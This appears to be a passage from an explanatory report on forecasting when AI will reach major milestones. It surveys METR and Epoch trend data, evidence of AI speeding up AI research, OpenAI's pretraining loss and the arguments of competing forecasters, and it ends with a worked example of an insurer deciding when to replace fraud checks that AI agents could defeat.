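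The pace could change. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, attributes the faster doubling since 2024 to reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training. Companies could expand this stage quickly while it used only a small part of their computing budgets. A stage that takes 2% of the budget can grow tenfold and still leave most of the budget for other things, but one that takes 50% can at most double. The essay therefore expected growth to slow towards a doubling every seven months in 2026 or 2027. METR's November figures did not show this slowdown.

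Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also dates the acceleration to the arrival of reasoning models, when companies began using much more reinforcement learning. But one of its four measures showed no acceleration. That measure comes from a test of unusual programming problems in which a model gets five attempts and no outside tools, and companies have not concentrated on those conditions in training. The trend in time horizons may therefore describe the work that companies are training their models for, and be a much weaker guide to other work.

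### AI that speeds up AI research

Extending a trend assumes that progress continues at a steady rate. If AI does part of the research that produces better AI, the rate can rise. Suppose the next improvement takes 12 months of research at today's speed, and every improvement doubles the speed of research. The one after would take six months, the next three, and any number of improvements would fit into two years. But if each improvement is also twice as hard to find as the one before, every one takes 12 months and the rate of improvement stays constant. Much of the debate over an "intelligence explosion" is about which case is closer to the truth.

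The best-known evidence that the speed-up has started comes from METR's study of Anthropic. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that the company's scores on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI might account for about 80% of the acceleration, but it had no decisive evidence, and Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves. METR also said that AI systems had not yet carried out major, high-impact model-training tasks on their own.

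The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, based its latest forecast largely on this study. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI is progressing 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would. Arithmetic gives about the same result, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, for a total of 1.72. METR said that an overall speed-up of 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it, and the same calculation turns those figures into 1.2 and 2.6.

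The group then asked when AI companies would have a "Superhuman AI Researcher". This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. It used several methods:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Its full model, keeping only the runs with a 1.7-fold AI speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extending recent gains in "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
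| Extending the speed-up that each extra point of capability brings | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extending staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

All the contributors now think this will probably happen in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

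Several rows depend on the same METR estimate or on information from the same company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The first row is the most fragile. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of Lifland and colleagues' model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November. With a mismatch that large, either the model or the measurement may be wrong. They keep the measurement and discard the model runs that don't match it. If the true speed-up is 1.2, they have discarded the more accurate runs. They do say that the forecast date moves later if they also require the runs to show a speed-up of only 1.2 in May.

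Anthropic's acceleration may have another explanation. In a forum comment posted after METR's study (in the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models also began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced large-scale reasoning training. Nobody attributed that speedup to AI doing research, because the agents of 2024 were too weak. Anthropic's models showed no such jump until late 2025, so perhaps the same one-off gain reached Anthropic later. In that case the pace would stay at its new level, and AI's share of the acceleration would be far below 80%.

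A controlled experiment could settle some of this. METR had been running the obvious one, which compares how fast software developers finish tasks with and without AI, but it no longer gives reliable results. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), some developers declined to join the newer trial or withheld tasks they expected AI to speed up, so the trial probably underestimated the benefit. Others now run several agents at once, which makes the time per task hard to define.

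### A faster fall in prediction error

OpenAI supplied a different kind of evidence in late November. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a language model learns to predict text. Its loss is its average surprise at text it has not seen:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

N is the number of tokens in the text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower loss means better predictions. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports this loss for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the company's own code, and proposes it as a shared measure of progress.

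In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of the 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability a model gives to the right token used to rise by about 2% a year and now rises by about 17%. The exact ratio depends on how one draws the lines, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives a range of four to ten.

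Loss is an incomplete measure of a model's capabilities. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while OpenAI's models went from handling tasks of a few minutes to handling tasks of several hours. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that the loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that comes after pretraining.

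The loss also shows a break in early 2026 that, according to Techkoll, appears in neither Epoch's capability index nor METR's. METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use long answers, so scores can rise while the loss stays flat, or the loss can fall while scores stay flat. Anthropic's loss has also fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear.

The break in OpenAI's figures could be due to AI help with research or to ordinary catching up. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI struggled to scale up its pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated human research at once. That would produce a steep fall followed by a return to something like the old slope. The two explanations predict different things for 2027, so new data should help to resolve the dispute.

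How much AI could improve pretraining depends partly on whether it can produce better data as well as better model designs. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the published methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If this result holds for much larger models, an AI that only invented better designs would speed up the smaller source of progress, but AI can also select and write training data.

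### Why forecasters still disagree

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews many AI researchers, has argued on both sides. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), he made one of the more serious cases against current methods. A new employee is often of little use at first but becomes valuable after months of learning on the job. A language model stops learning when its training ends, and a user can't teach it the way a manager teaches a person. GPT-5's score of zero for storing new memories supports this objection, as does the case of the shop agent that lost track of its own attendance policy.

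Earlier in 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In November, he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was AI's rapid progress in mathematics. OpenAI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September, and more results followed. In early December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing spaces that match an ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly.

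These results refute the old argument that language models can only recombine what people have already worked out, since experts had failed at these problems for decades. The results are also evidence about what models could do in AI research, because much of that research has a score, such as the loss, that shows whether an idea worked. But a model can try thousands of proofs and have a program check them with little computing power, whereas testing an idea about training may take weeks on expensive computers.

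Researcher Ege Erdil's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025) makes a central argument for later dates, that progress needs computing power for experiments as well as ideas. Suppose a research project spends 40% of its time waiting for experiments to run. If AI does everything else ten times as fast, the project finishes only about 2.2 times as fast. Even if AI did that work instantly, the project would finish only 2.5 times as fast. The AI Futures Project responds that a researcher with better research taste needs fewer experiments to reach the same result. In a debate with other researchers in late November 2026, Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029.

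Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect slow change for a different reason. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they accept that AI is transformative, that its abilities will keep improving quickly and that it may automate AI research. But they think people and organisations will set the pace of its effects, since companies have to reorganise work and decide whom to hold responsible. Waymo's record fits this view. Its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but the published figures cover only five metropolitan areas. The argument is more reassuring about jobs than about crime, because fraudsters can adopt a new model without anyone's approval.

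They also describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. METR's latest tests support this, but they also show progress on open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing new evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago.

Some researchers doubt that any amount of improvement of this kind will be enough. In a survey for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, published in March 2025, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up existing approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has argued since 2022 that a machine needs an internal model of the world that lets it predict the results of its actions, and that learning to predict text does not provide one. The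 mathematical results don't refute this, because a proof requires no knowledge of how objects behave. But fraud and hacking don't require that knowledge either, so those risks would remain even if LeCun is right about general intelligence. And if current systems become good enough at research, they might find the missing method themselves.

On balance, the evidence from 2026 makes the survey dates look too late for AI research and other work whose results can be checked. But the case for 2027 in particular still depends heavily on one study of one company. The company could redact what it did not want published, and EconoTimes reports that it removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative.

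### What each date refers to

| Forecast | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Does most professions as well as a typical person | 2040 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Does every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Could do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | 80% success on eight-hour software tasks | 2030 |
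| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, if it happens this century | 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | 2047 |
| Trend in time horizons | 50% success on year-long software tasks | May 2028 to January 2030 |
| Lifland and colleagues | Replaces the best human AI researchers | Probably 2027 |
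| Lifland and colleagues | Beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Patel | Matches the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years |
| Patel | Matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | Beats any human expert, after an intelligence explosion | 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | 2040 |

The same people give very different dates depending on the milestone. The institute's experts expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 20 years before it surpasses humans in every non-physical occupation. The researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues gave dates 69 years apart for two descriptions of nearly the same milestone.

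Differences in milestones don't fully explain the gap between forecasts. The AI Futures Project expects AI to beat top experts at virtually all tasks some 20 years before the institute's panel expects it to beat 90th-percentile professionals in every non-physical occupation, even though the two milestones are about equally demanding. The panel answered before the results of the summer and autumn, which may account for part of the gap. The rest is disagreement about how fast AI will improve.

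Comparing medians can also make forecasters seem to disagree more than they do. Erdil's median of 2040 is far from a forecast of 2027, but Erdil still gives about a 20% chance that AI will surpass human experts before 2029, and the AI Futures Project gives a 35–65% chance that it will before 2028. Someone who has to prepare for that event would take a 20% chance seriously.

Forecasters also revise their dates. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, traced how Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project moved their AGI dates later during 2025 and earlier again in early 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for the automation of coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within about three months. Revising a forecast in response to new evidence is good practice, but a plan that works only if the current median is right will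 soon be out of date.

### Planning with a range of dates

An assessor usually needs to estimate when AI will be able to defeat a particular safeguard rather than when AGI will arrive, and the safeguard may be defeated much earlier. The assessor can then compare the chance that this happens before a replacement is ready with the cost of building the replacement too soon.

Suppose an insurer detects organised fraud by having staff telephone people who make household claims. The numbers in this example are invented. General agents that can hold thousands of convincing conversations and supply matching forged documents would make the calls ineffective. A new identity verification system would take two years to build, and the insurer can start now or in a year.

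If the agents arrive within the next two years, waiting leaves the insurer exposed for one extra year, at a cost of €20 million in false claims. Starting a year early costs €2 million in interest, upkeep and later changes, whether or not the agents arrive. If p is the chance of arrival within two years, the insurer should start now when

$$p \times €20 \text{ million} > €2 \text{ million}$$

or when p is above 10%. (Agents that arrive in the third year would also cause some loss, so the true threshold is a little lower.)

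The insurer does not have to decide which forecaster is right. Suppose it takes three views of the next two years and weights them by how far it trusts each:

| View | Chance of arrival within two years | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 60% | 25% | 15% |
| Middle | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Slow | 2% | 25% | 0.5% |
| **Combined** | | | **25.5%** |

Waiting would save €2 million but cost an expected €5.1 million, so the insurer should start. If it ignored the fast view and kept the other weights in proportion, the chance would be 14%, and it should still start. Waiting would make sense only if the slow view had at least about three-quarters of the weight, with the fast and middle views kept in proportion.

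The answer depends more on the size of the loss. If a year of exposure cost €5 million, the threshold would be 40% and the insurer should wait. It would then do better to estimate what false claims might cost than to read another forecast.

The time a safeguard takes to build matters just as much. If the insurer could install the new checks in a month, it could test every month whether AI agents can deceive its staff, and buy the checks when the agents began to succeed. If installation took two years, the insurer would be without the checks for about two years after the test showed it needed them. Paying for the design and the supplier contracts now might cut the remaining work to nine months, at a fraction of the full cost, and the insurer could wait to see another generation of models before deciding on the rest.
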